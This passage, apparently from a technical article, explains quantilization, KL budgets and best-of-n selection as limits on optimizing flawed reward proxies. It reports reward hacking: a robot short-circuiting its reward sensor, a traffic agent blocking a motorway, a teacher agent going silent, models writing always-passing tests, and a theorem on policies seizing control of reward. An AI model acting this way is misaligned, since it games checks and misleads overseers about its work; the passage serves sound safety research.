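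The exact method is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are V, the guaranteed value, and φ(s,a), the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and they are zero in states that the base policy never visits. They also have to be consistent with the way the environment works:

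Σ_a φ(s,a) = (1 − λ)·z(s) + λ · Σ φ(s′,a′)·T(s | s′,a′)

Here λ is the factor by which each step counts for less than the one before, z(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T is the probability of moving to s from s′ after action a′. The second sum runs over all earlier states and actions. The equation means that the agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. For every state s that the base policy visits, the program then requires

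V ≤ (expected reward) − η · Σ_a φ(s,a) / b(s)

This line covers the case where the adversary puts the whole penalty on s. The computer maximizes V, then calculates the probability of action a in state s by dividing φ(s,a) by the total time spent in s. If the designers have a complete model of the environment, quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than finding an ordinary optimal policy.

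### Costs that depend on history, and unknown environments

Kosoy's penalties apply to states, so they miss harm that depends on how the agent reached a state. Adding information to the state sometimes solves this. For example, if the state includes the amount of medicine in a patient's blood, an ordinary penalty on states covers an overdose from repeated doses that are each harmless. In Taylor's example of the AI that spells out a program with its share trades, the state would have to include every trade so far. A million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible histories, and a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take far too long with that many.

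The method also requires designers to know how the environment responds to every action. An agent that has to learn this by experiment may fall into a trap, a state from which it can't recover. Kosoy planned to extend quantilization to such cases by assuming that the base policy seldom falls into traps. Her later *Delegative reinforcement learning*, which MIRI announced in 2019, takes a related approach in which the agent occasionally hands a decision to an outside advisor. This makes it possible to limit the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment, without assuming that the environment has no traps or that the agent can start again after each episode. In 2018, Kosoy planned to combine the two ideas by using the advisor as the base policy. The agent would learn that policy as it went along, and its regret could then grow in proportion to the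 rate at which the advisor falls into traps.

Kosoy has since used quantilization in an argument about an AI assistant that might corrupt its user's judgement. If the user's own policy would lead to corruption with probability ε, an assistant that quantilizes that policy with fraction q causes corruption with probability at most ε/q. The argument uses the quantilizer only to prove that a reasonably safe policy exists, and the assistant may look for a better one that meets the same safety condition.

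### Choosing a state and staying there

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues designed an agent that explores an unknown environment before it quantilizes. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in *corrupt* states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there.

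The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. This is a quantilizer over states with a uniform base distribution. The agent selects only once, so the optimization doesn't compound over steps.

The guarantee requires that at most m of the N states are corrupt, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state. Good states must also be common enough that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of at least 1/2.

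It follows that at least (1 − δ)·N states pass the threshold. At most m of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The agent's average regret per step is therefore at most

1 − δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)·N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives a regret bound of 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². The regret is therefore at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, the largest possible, because a single corrupt state is enough to attract it.

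Most tasks don't allow an agent to earn a high reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues explain why choosing at random among policies with a high observed reward can fail in these tasks. If there are many ways to reach and leave the shower, many high-scoring policies get all their reward there, and a random choice among the high-scoring policies almost always leads to the shower. The more general version of their agent therefore chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states, and is more likely to choose a policy that draws on a larger group. The same problem affects any whole-trajectory quantilizer whose base distribution contains many variants of one bad plan.

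The general agent doesn't need the assumptions about staying in one state and about good states being common. However, it has to evaluate every stationary policy, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is also weak in environments where the agent spends most of its time travelling between good states.

The simple quantilizing agent was tested on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. A standard reinforcement-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and its average true reward never exceeded about 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ, which is close to the 0.72 expected from a random choice among the four goal tiles and the corrupt one. Results varied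 widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

With a single goal tile, a random choice between that tile and the corrupt one should average 0.45, but the agent scored only 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at the three thresholds, so the program evidently did not choose evenly between them. Most of the tiles were also poor, so the grid did not meet the assumption that good states are common, and a guarantee like the 0.06 one did not apply.

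### Acting through a whole episode

Carey quantilized over many steps in a simpler way, by training networks to imitate the best-scoring recordings of people playing. Each recording covered a complete episode, and Carey ranked the recordings by total proxy reward. He had 901 for the driving task, 3,835 for the hopping robot and 380 for pinball. Selection happened once, over whole episodes, and the trained network then chose each action from the current state without any further ranking. Selection also left few recordings to learn from, only about 38 for the hopping robot at q = 0.01.

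A network of this kind can combine the first half of one recording with the second half of another if the two pass through the same state. It may then produce a sequence that nobody played, so the guarantee for whole sequences no longer holds. Kosoy's averaging argument suggests that this recombination matters little for costs that depend on states, because in a deterministic environment a perfect imitator spends as much time in each state as the selected players did.

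Another problem is that, if chance affects the score, the highest-scoring recordings include some in which the player took a foolish risk and got lucky. The network can learn to take the same risk, but it won't reliably get the same result.

*Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, faces the same problem, though it takes a different approach. It would train an agent by reinforcement learning to sample from the base policy's trajectories whose total reward reaches a threshold. At each step, the agent multiplies the base probability of each action by the chance that the base policy would still reach the threshold after that action. In a deterministic environment, this reproduces whole-trajectory quantilization exactly, even though the agent acts one step at a time.

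In the corridor, the agent departs from the base policy only when it would otherwise risk missing the threshold, while the per-step quantilizer pushes right at every move. Suppose the threshold is to end in cell 5 or beyond. In cell 9 with one move left, the agent will meet the threshold whichever way it goes, so it flips a coin like the base policy. In cell 4 with one move left, it has to go right.

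Such an agent must track the reward it has already earned, since this determines how much more it needs. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the rule also treats good luck as though the agent could choose it, which can make the agent take or avoid risks for no good reason. The obvious fix is to choose among complete policies by their expected reward, but Kolb considers this too hard to break down into single actions.

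### Large state spaces

Kosoy's linear program has to list every state, which is impossible for a robot with a camera or for a simulated city. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the base policy's, and reduce the agent's reward wherever this ratio is high.

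They penalize the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) of the occupancies, which is the agent's average density ratio minus 1. If the ratio is 2 wherever the agent goes, χ² is 1. Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare extremes than KL divergence. For the earlier agent that picks a one-in-a-million option 1% of the time, χ² is about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.08 nats.

Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r across the states and actions of the base policy. If both improvements over the base policy are measured in standard deviations, then

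true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8, proxy rewards are normally distributed, and the agent keeps the top half. The proxy improves by about 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 1, so the true reward improves by at least about 0.25 standard deviations. If the proxy had improved by less than 0.6, the theorem would not have guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula because the occupancy already includes the effect of earlier moves on later states.

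Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with one on action probabilities in four tasks with flawed proxies. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ² as the measure, and each is set to its best strength.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
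| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.2 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every task. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the agent's cars blocked a motorway entrance so that the traffic already on the motorway could move freely. Either penalty prevented these disasters. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, however, only the penalty on occupancy led to an improvement over the base policy. In the traffic task, the two penalties worked almost equally well.

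A limit on χ² protects less well against rare disasters than Kosoy's cap does. If the base policy spends a millionth of its time in some terrible state, a cap of 2 on the ratio lets the agent spend at most two millionths of its time there. A χ² limit of 1 lets it spend up to about a thousandth, because the limit applies to an average and the agent can offset one extreme ratio by staying close to the base policy everywhere else. The ratios are also just estimates from the neural network, which has few examples to learn from in states the base policy seldom visits.

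Laidlaw and colleagues note that limiting actions and limiting occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the whole answer counts as one action. They expect the two to differ once developers train language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, where each answer changes what comes next.

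## A language model with a fixed KL budget for a whole conversation

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. A long conversation can involve many thousands of actions.

Developers usually train such a model in two stages. First it learns to predict human text, which gives them a base policy. Then reinforcement learning raises its score on a reward model, which is the proxy utility. To stop the second stage from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

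average reward − β · KL(agent ‖ base policy)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The model usually receives the reward once, at the end of the answer, while the training program applies the penalty at each token. A *KL budget* replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence. Designers can set the limit for each token or for the whole conversation, and the two can differ greatly.

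### How divergence adds up over tokens

As with any sequence of moves, the density ratio of a text is the product of the density ratios of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln( Q(text)/P(text) ) = Σ ln( Q(token | text so far) / P(token | text so far) )

Averaging both sides over the texts that the agent writes turns the left side into the KL divergence of the whole text. On the right, the average of each term is the expected KL divergence at that token:

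KL(whole text) = E_Q[ KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 + … + KL at token T ]

This is the *chain rule* for KL divergence. It also holds for a conversation, because the other speaker's words cancel out, just as an environment's responses do. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds that the sum must include the decision to stop writing.

If each token's divergence is at most δ, a text of at most L tokens has a divergence of at most L × δ. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives this bound for a single turn of an agent. An agent can reach a limit of 0.04 nats per token by making each token it writes only about 4% likelier, but over 256 tokens this limit allows about 10 nats, the same divergence as whole-trajectory quantilization with q = 1/22,000. Over 100,000 tokens it allows 4,000 nats, which corresponds to a q of about 10^(−1737).

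How much total divergence a per-token limit allows also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that "2024" can be one to four tokens, so the same limit can allow four times as much divergence for the same four digits. Some systems divide the KL divergence by the length of the text, which lets the total grow with length.

Divergence in trained models is also uneven across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter language model before and after two kinds of reinforcement learning, using competition mathematics problems. The model's predictions had hardly changed at more than 83% of token positions under one method, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% under the other. A low average divergence per token is therefore compatible with large divergence at a few tokens.

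### Why a KL budget is weaker than a cap on the density ratio

Suppose the base policy would cause some disaster with probability p. The cheapest way for an agent to raise this to q is to multiply the probability of every disastrous conversation by q/p and shrink all the others equally. The KL divergence is then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The table shows the highest q that different budgets allow when p is one in a million. The last column gives the limit on q under a density-ratio cap of e^b, where b is the budget in nats.

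| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability under the budget | Highest probability under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can cause the disaster about three times in four, while the cap allows it about once in 45. The gap widens for rarer events. If the base probability p is one in a trillion, the budget still allows 39%, but the cap allows only 1 in 45 million. The cap's limit falls in proportion to p, while the budget's limit is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of 1/p.

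The number games show how this weakness builds up over many steps. Over 100 games, whole-trajectory quantilization with q = 1/8 gained 4.75 points, with a KL divergence of 2.08 nats and a cost factor of 8. An agent that uses the same 2.08 nats optimally gains about 5.9 points. It can do this by making higher numbers slightly more likely in each game, with no number becoming more than 1.4 times as likely. But those ratios multiply across the games, so its cost factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

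*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence doesn't limit the average proxy reward when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely high values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, so the average is 2. Rewards above a million then occur once in a trillion tries. An agent that obtains them once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise copies the base policy, averages about 22 with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the high rewards come from errors in the reward model, the agent's work is no more useful than before. Someone watching the agent would see ordinary behaviour almost every time.

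Two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, so this exact failure is unlikely with them. In theory, a KL penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, though Kwa and colleagues doubt this independence holds in practice. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the work posted on the Alignment Forum, designers can prevent the failure by limiting the reward itself or by capping the density ratio of each action, much as a quantilizer does.

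### The teacher who stopped talking

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues gave a language model a fixed KL budget for a whole conversation. The reward had an upper limit, so heavy tails did not affect the results.

The agent plays a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an openly available language model, writes the student's lines and is also the teacher's base policy. Another model rates how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that rating is the agent's reward. The conversation ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. A cheerful student is a plausible sign of good teaching when teachers behave normally, but nobody would want an agent to pursue cheerfulness above everything else.

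Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty for each token but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, and a strong one prevented it from learning anything. They therefore built the budget into the agent's network. Before each token, the network outputs new token probabilities and the amount of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixes these probabilities with the base policy's so that the divergence matches that amount. After each token, it subtracts the logarithm of that token's density ratio from the budget. The budget rose gradually from zero to its full size during the first half of training.

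They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the four as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the aim is to study strong optimization, but it leaves only three agents for each budget and gives little evidence of how often a 10-nat budget leads to the same result.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many fit into 256 tokens. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing, and they couldn't always keep the student silent. They used almost all of their budget to move the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

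Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. A language model continues patterns, so once the teacher has been silent several times, the base policy predicts more silence. Suppose it gives silence a probability of 1% at the teacher's first turn, then 20%, 60% and 95% as the silences accumulate. The first four silent turns then add 4.6 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.05 nats, or about 6.8 in total, and later ones add almost nothing. If the probability stayed at 1%, twenty silent turns would add 92 nats. The agent's earlier replies change the base policy's predictions in a conversation, whereas the base distribution in the number games was the same in every game, so each selection there added the full amount.

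OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | Base policy, 88.7% | Base policy, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | Base policy, 84.7% | Base policy, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

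Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the agents with 10 nats gave empty replies about as often as before, and those with 20 nats gave them more often. The switch uses up divergence only once, and a longer conversation leaves more tokens after it. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens have the same average, 0.039 nats per token, but the larger total allows a more complete switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

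They also argue that the agents moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. This argument works for an agent that is almost always silent. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, the divergence would exceed 10 nats only if such conversations were rarer than about one in a million (see the earlier table), which may well be true, but nobody measured it.

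### Why simple behaviour costs so little

Training an imitator makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, but a safety guarantee needs KL(agent ‖ human) to be small. Suppose a human never takes some action and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. KL(human ‖ imitator) is then only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, but KL(agent ‖ human) is infinite because the agent sometimes takes the action that the human never takes.

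The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how an agent could exploit this gap. It concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts the human's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might be predicting them. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), and programs that predict badly lose weight as more data arrives.

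Suppose an event happens for the first time. For any program that predicts the human well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts that the human will pursue nearly the highest possible reward. The second program needs extra instructions to recognize the event, calculate the reward and search for a plan that scores above a chosen target. If these instructions take Δ bits, the second program's starting weight is 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.

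All the data from before the event fit both programs equally well, so no amount of training changes this ratio. Since every program has such a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For every sequence of actions after the event, it follows that

P(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · Q(actions)

where P is the imitator and Q is the policy that pursues nearly the highest reward. The density ratio is therefore at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the cost is at most 69 nats, however long the agent goes on acting. A limit of 0.04 nats per token over 100,000 tokens would cover that more than fifty times.

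Capping the density ratio would not solve this problem, because the proof bounds the ratio for every sequence. A quantilizer that selects whole trajectories from this imitator, with q at or below 2^(−Δ), would score at least as well as some of these near-optimal plans. The weakness is in the base policy, which gives too much probability to things the human would never do.

The agent can also save its whole KL budget until the event occurs because, by the chain rule, it uses none of it while it copies the imitator. Dividing the budget among steps in advance, as a method called Anchored Decoding does, limits this saving.

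More training data hardly helps, because simple new events never run out. For example, the arrival of step 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe but far in the future. Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They argue that makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since new road conditions keep appearing despite enormous datasets.

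Limiting the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two policies, would be worse than limiting KL. With a limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability to the plan with the highest reward, even if a trustworthy base policy would never choose that plan. A finite KL budget at least rules out anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

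The theorem assumes exact Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, and an agent that can find a near-optimal plan. It proves that such a policy exists within the KL budget, but not that training will find it. Concluding that the policy is dangerous requires the separate assumption that near-maximal reward is attainable only by harmful means, such as seizing control of the reward. Nobody has measured the constant part of Δ, which covers basic programming, for a real language model.

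The experiment tests only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour with little KL divergence and gain reward by doing so. But the behaviour in the experiment, silence, is simple in itself, whereas the behaviour in the theorem is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward. The experiment also included no unprecedented event and no capable planner, and the harm was at most a condescending teacher. The conference version of the paper, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

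### Newer tests of KL penalties

Several studies from 2026 test how KL penalties affect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. They vary the penalty's strength instead of setting a fixed budget, so their results are more relevant to the practical value of staying close to a base model than to the theorem.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a weaker judge, then had a stronger judge evaluate the results. The trained models showed similar reward hacking whether the KL penalty's weight, β, was 0, 0.1 or in between.

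A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used programming tasks in which a model could cheat by writing its own test function that always passes. Without any penalty, the model cheated in up to 49.8% of its answers. A strong KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also held accuracy to within three percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method discouraged cheating while keeping the accuracy gained from training.

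How much a penalty helps also depends on how well the base model behaves. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced the share of hacks among the answers the reward accepted, and 97.8% of answers were correct. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 pulled the model back towards the base model's mixture of honest answers and hacks, and accuracy fell to 82.1%.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, and finds that periodically resetting the reference model for the KL penalty helps in the same way. However, after each reset the penalty measures divergence from a model that has already moved, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing, as it does for an agent that re-plans.

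None of these studies gives an agent a fixed total budget and then lengthens the task, as the teacher experiment did.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that gives an action no more probability than the human would, and asks the human when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

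This *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of plausible models of the human. It ranks all models by their current weight and includes each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. Suppose one model of a doctor gives three treatments probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 35% and 5%. The imitator chooses the first treatment with probability 60%, the second with probability 30%, and never the third, and it asks the doctor in the remaining 10% of cases.

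If the true model of the human starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Replacing the human's probabilities with these lower ones can only raise the density ratio, so

KL(agent ‖ human) ≤ KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator)

A budget of 10 nats relative to the imitator then also limits the KL divergence from the human to at most 10 nats. The same reasoning applies to a density-ratio cap, so a quantilizer based on this imitator would regain its guarantee relative to the human. The twin programs from the theorem may also be in the set, but they can't raise the probability of an action that the true model rules out.

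The main drawback is that the imitator needs continued human supervision. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of its probabilities of asking the human have a finite expected sum, even over infinite time. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

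They tested the design on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million models of the agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The proven bound is far weaker. If all the models started with equal weight, it would allow the sum of the cubes to reach about 10⁵⁰, so it sets no limit for a task of this length.

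The proof also requires the imitator's set of models to include the true model of the human, and the designers have to guess that model's initial weight to choose α. Nobody knows how to approximate the method for a large language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

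Another approach applies the pessimism to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one, the language model did better without a penalty. This approach avoids tying the agent to human behaviour, but it gives no guarantee relative to a trusted human.

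In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the silent teacher to an adversarial image, which fools a classifier through changes too small for a person to notice. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal. By the chain rule, a summary never has a larger KL divergence than the text it comes from, so this check would help only if it had a tighter limit or a better standard of what is normal.

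Another commenter objected that the remedy works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never take the steps that lead to it. A reply questioned whether rewards extend to new situations more reliably than a sense of normal behaviour does. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach limits what a superhuman system could achieve, and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" without being catastrophic. With a budget of 10 nats relative to the human, an agent could always carry out a plan that the human would produce once in 22,000 attempts, but no finite budget would allow a plan with a step that the human would never take.

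## Best-of-n selection applied to blocks of text or to whole answers

Developers can also use best-of-n to raise a language model's scores without training it. Readers then see answers from a different distribution than the base policy's. How far apart the two distributions are depends on n and on how often the program selects.

### The KL divergence of one selection

The calculation needs only the rank of each answer. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n·u^(n−1). This is also its density ratio, since the base density is 1, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

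KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because ln u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats each answer as a single point on the scale from 0 to 1, but an answer with a probability of 10% takes up a tenth of the scale. The formula counts the rise in the density ratio across that tenth. The answer has only one density ratio, which is the average over the tenth, and this averaging lowers the KL divergence. In their example, a model gives two answers equally often. At most, best-of-n always chooses the better one, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and grows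 without limit.

The formula is almost exact when the model rarely gives the same answer twice. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two random answers are identical. For n = 16 that multiplier is 480, so the error stays below 0.05 nats if no more than one pair of answers in 10,000 matches. Long essays easily meet this condition. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overstated the divergence even when n was about 20.

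### Selecting block by block

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied best-of-n while the model was still writing. The model writes n alternatives for the next block of text, each of a fixed length, such as 32 tokens. A second model, the *prefix scorer*, estimates the average reward the finished answer would earn if the base policy wrote the rest. The program keeps the block with the highest estimate and repeats the process until the answer ends. A user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for n complete answers.

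The KL divergences of the blocks add up by the chain rule, so the limit for an answer of ten blocks is ten times the limit for a single selection. The density ratios of the blocks multiply. The table compares the two methods for n = 16. Its last row assumes that each block's score is a random number between 0 and 1 and that an answer's score is the sum of its ten block scores.

| | Best of 16 whole answers | Best of 16 in each of ten blocks |
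|---|---|---|
| Blocks of text written | 160 | 160 |
| Highest possible KL divergence | 1.8 nats | 18.4 nats |
| Highest possible density ratio | 16 | 16¹⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
| Average score | 6.6 | 9.4 |

Both methods generate the same amount of text. But whole-answer selection compares 16 finished answers, in which a strong first block may come with a weak second one. Block selection continues from the strongest first block, then from the strongest second block, and so on. If the blocks don't affect each other, the result is the best of the 16¹⁰ answers that the 160 blocks could form. Beirami and colleagues describe this as an effective n that grows exponentially. A developer would need to draw about 250 million whole answers to reach 18.4 nats.

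As in the number games, the number of samples required limits selection among complete sequences far more than selection step by step. With whole answers, each additional nat of divergence multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. With blocks, every 16 additional block samples add at most 1.84 nats, so the number needed for strong selection grows in proportion to the divergence instead of exponentially.

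Suppose an answer is harmful only if each of its ten blocks is among the highest-scoring sixteenth of the possible continuations. The base policy writes such an answer once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Choosing the best of 16 whole answers raises this to at most once in 69 billion, while choosing the best of 16 for every block raises it to about once in 82. Choosing block by block takes no more computation than choosing among whole answers, so a developer who relied on such answers requiring too much sampling to find would lose that protection.

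### Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues compared selection by token, block and whole answer, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Their token method raises the probability of next tokens with higher estimates from the prefix scorer, instead of drawing several samples.

In the first test, the reward was the length of the reply. Block selection with n = 6 had about the same reward and KL divergence as whole-answer selection with n = 50. The token method did worse than both, but better than models trained to earn the reward. In the second test, a larger PaLM 2 model judged how helpful and harmless the replies were. Whole-answer selection did best, block selection came second, and the token method hardly improved on the trained models. Whole-answer selection also beat block selection at summarizing Reddit posts. Longer blocks generally did better than shorter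 ones, up to the longest tested, 32 tokens.

Less accurate scoring may explain part of this. On test pairs of replies, the prefix scorers matched people's preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that ranked whole answers. The comparison may also have made short blocks look worse by using the upper bound for KL divergence. That bound overstates the divergence most when samples often repeat, and short continuations are more likely to repeat than long ones.

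The comparison covered only KL divergences below 10 nats because language models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. With ten blocks, the bound exceeds 10 nats once n reaches 7.

Block selection looks even better in comparisons that ignore KL divergence. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which scored replies by the lowest of several rewards, choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens beat choosing among 16 whole answers of 256 tokens. But by the formula above, the block method could have moved about 10.2 nats from the base policy, compared with 1.8 for choosing among whole answers.

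A method that earns a higher reward than another at the same KL divergence gains more proxy score for the same average departure from the base policy. In the length test, the higher score was a real improvement because length was the whole goal. When the reward model is only a proxy for the goal, the extra score may come from the reward model's errors, and a larger model used as a judge may make some of the same errors.

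Two methods with nearly equal KL divergence can also differ greatly in how well they protect against rare harm. In the example with ten random scores, choosing the better of two continuations in every block gives an average score of 6.67 at 1.93 nats. Choosing the best of 18 whole answers gives about 6.65 at 1.95 nats. But the highest possible density ratio is 1,024 for block selection and 18 for whole-answer selection, so block selection's guarantee is 57 times weaker, though it needs only 20 blocks of text instead of 180.

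Even a quantilizer looks worse than best-of-n on such a chart. Beirami and colleagues studied a method that draws answers until one reaches a fixed score, which amounts to an exact quantilizer. If one answer in eight reaches that score, the chosen answer beats a random one 93.8% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.08 nats. Best-of-21 wins 95.5% of the time at almost the same divergence, but its cost factor can reach 21, compared with 8 for the quantilizer.

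The average density ratio is a more useful measure for reward errors. Huang and colleagues use the fact that a reward model's average error on selected answers is at most its root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers times the square root of this ratio. For best-of-n, the ratio is n²/(2n − 1) per selection, and the ratios multiply across blocks. Choosing among 16 whole answers gives a ratio of 8.3, so the average error is at most 2.9 times the root-mean-square error. Choosing among 16 continuations in each of ten blocks raises that limit to about 38,000 times. The actual error may be much smaller, but a low error on the base policy's answers no longer guarantees a low error on the selected ones.

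### When more samples make answers worse

In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the possible loss from reward-model errors grows as √n, while the loss from missing good answers shrinks roughly as 1/n. The best n is therefore finite and roughly proportional to the typical error raised to the power −2/3, so if a reward model has an eighth of the error, the best number of samples is about four times as large.

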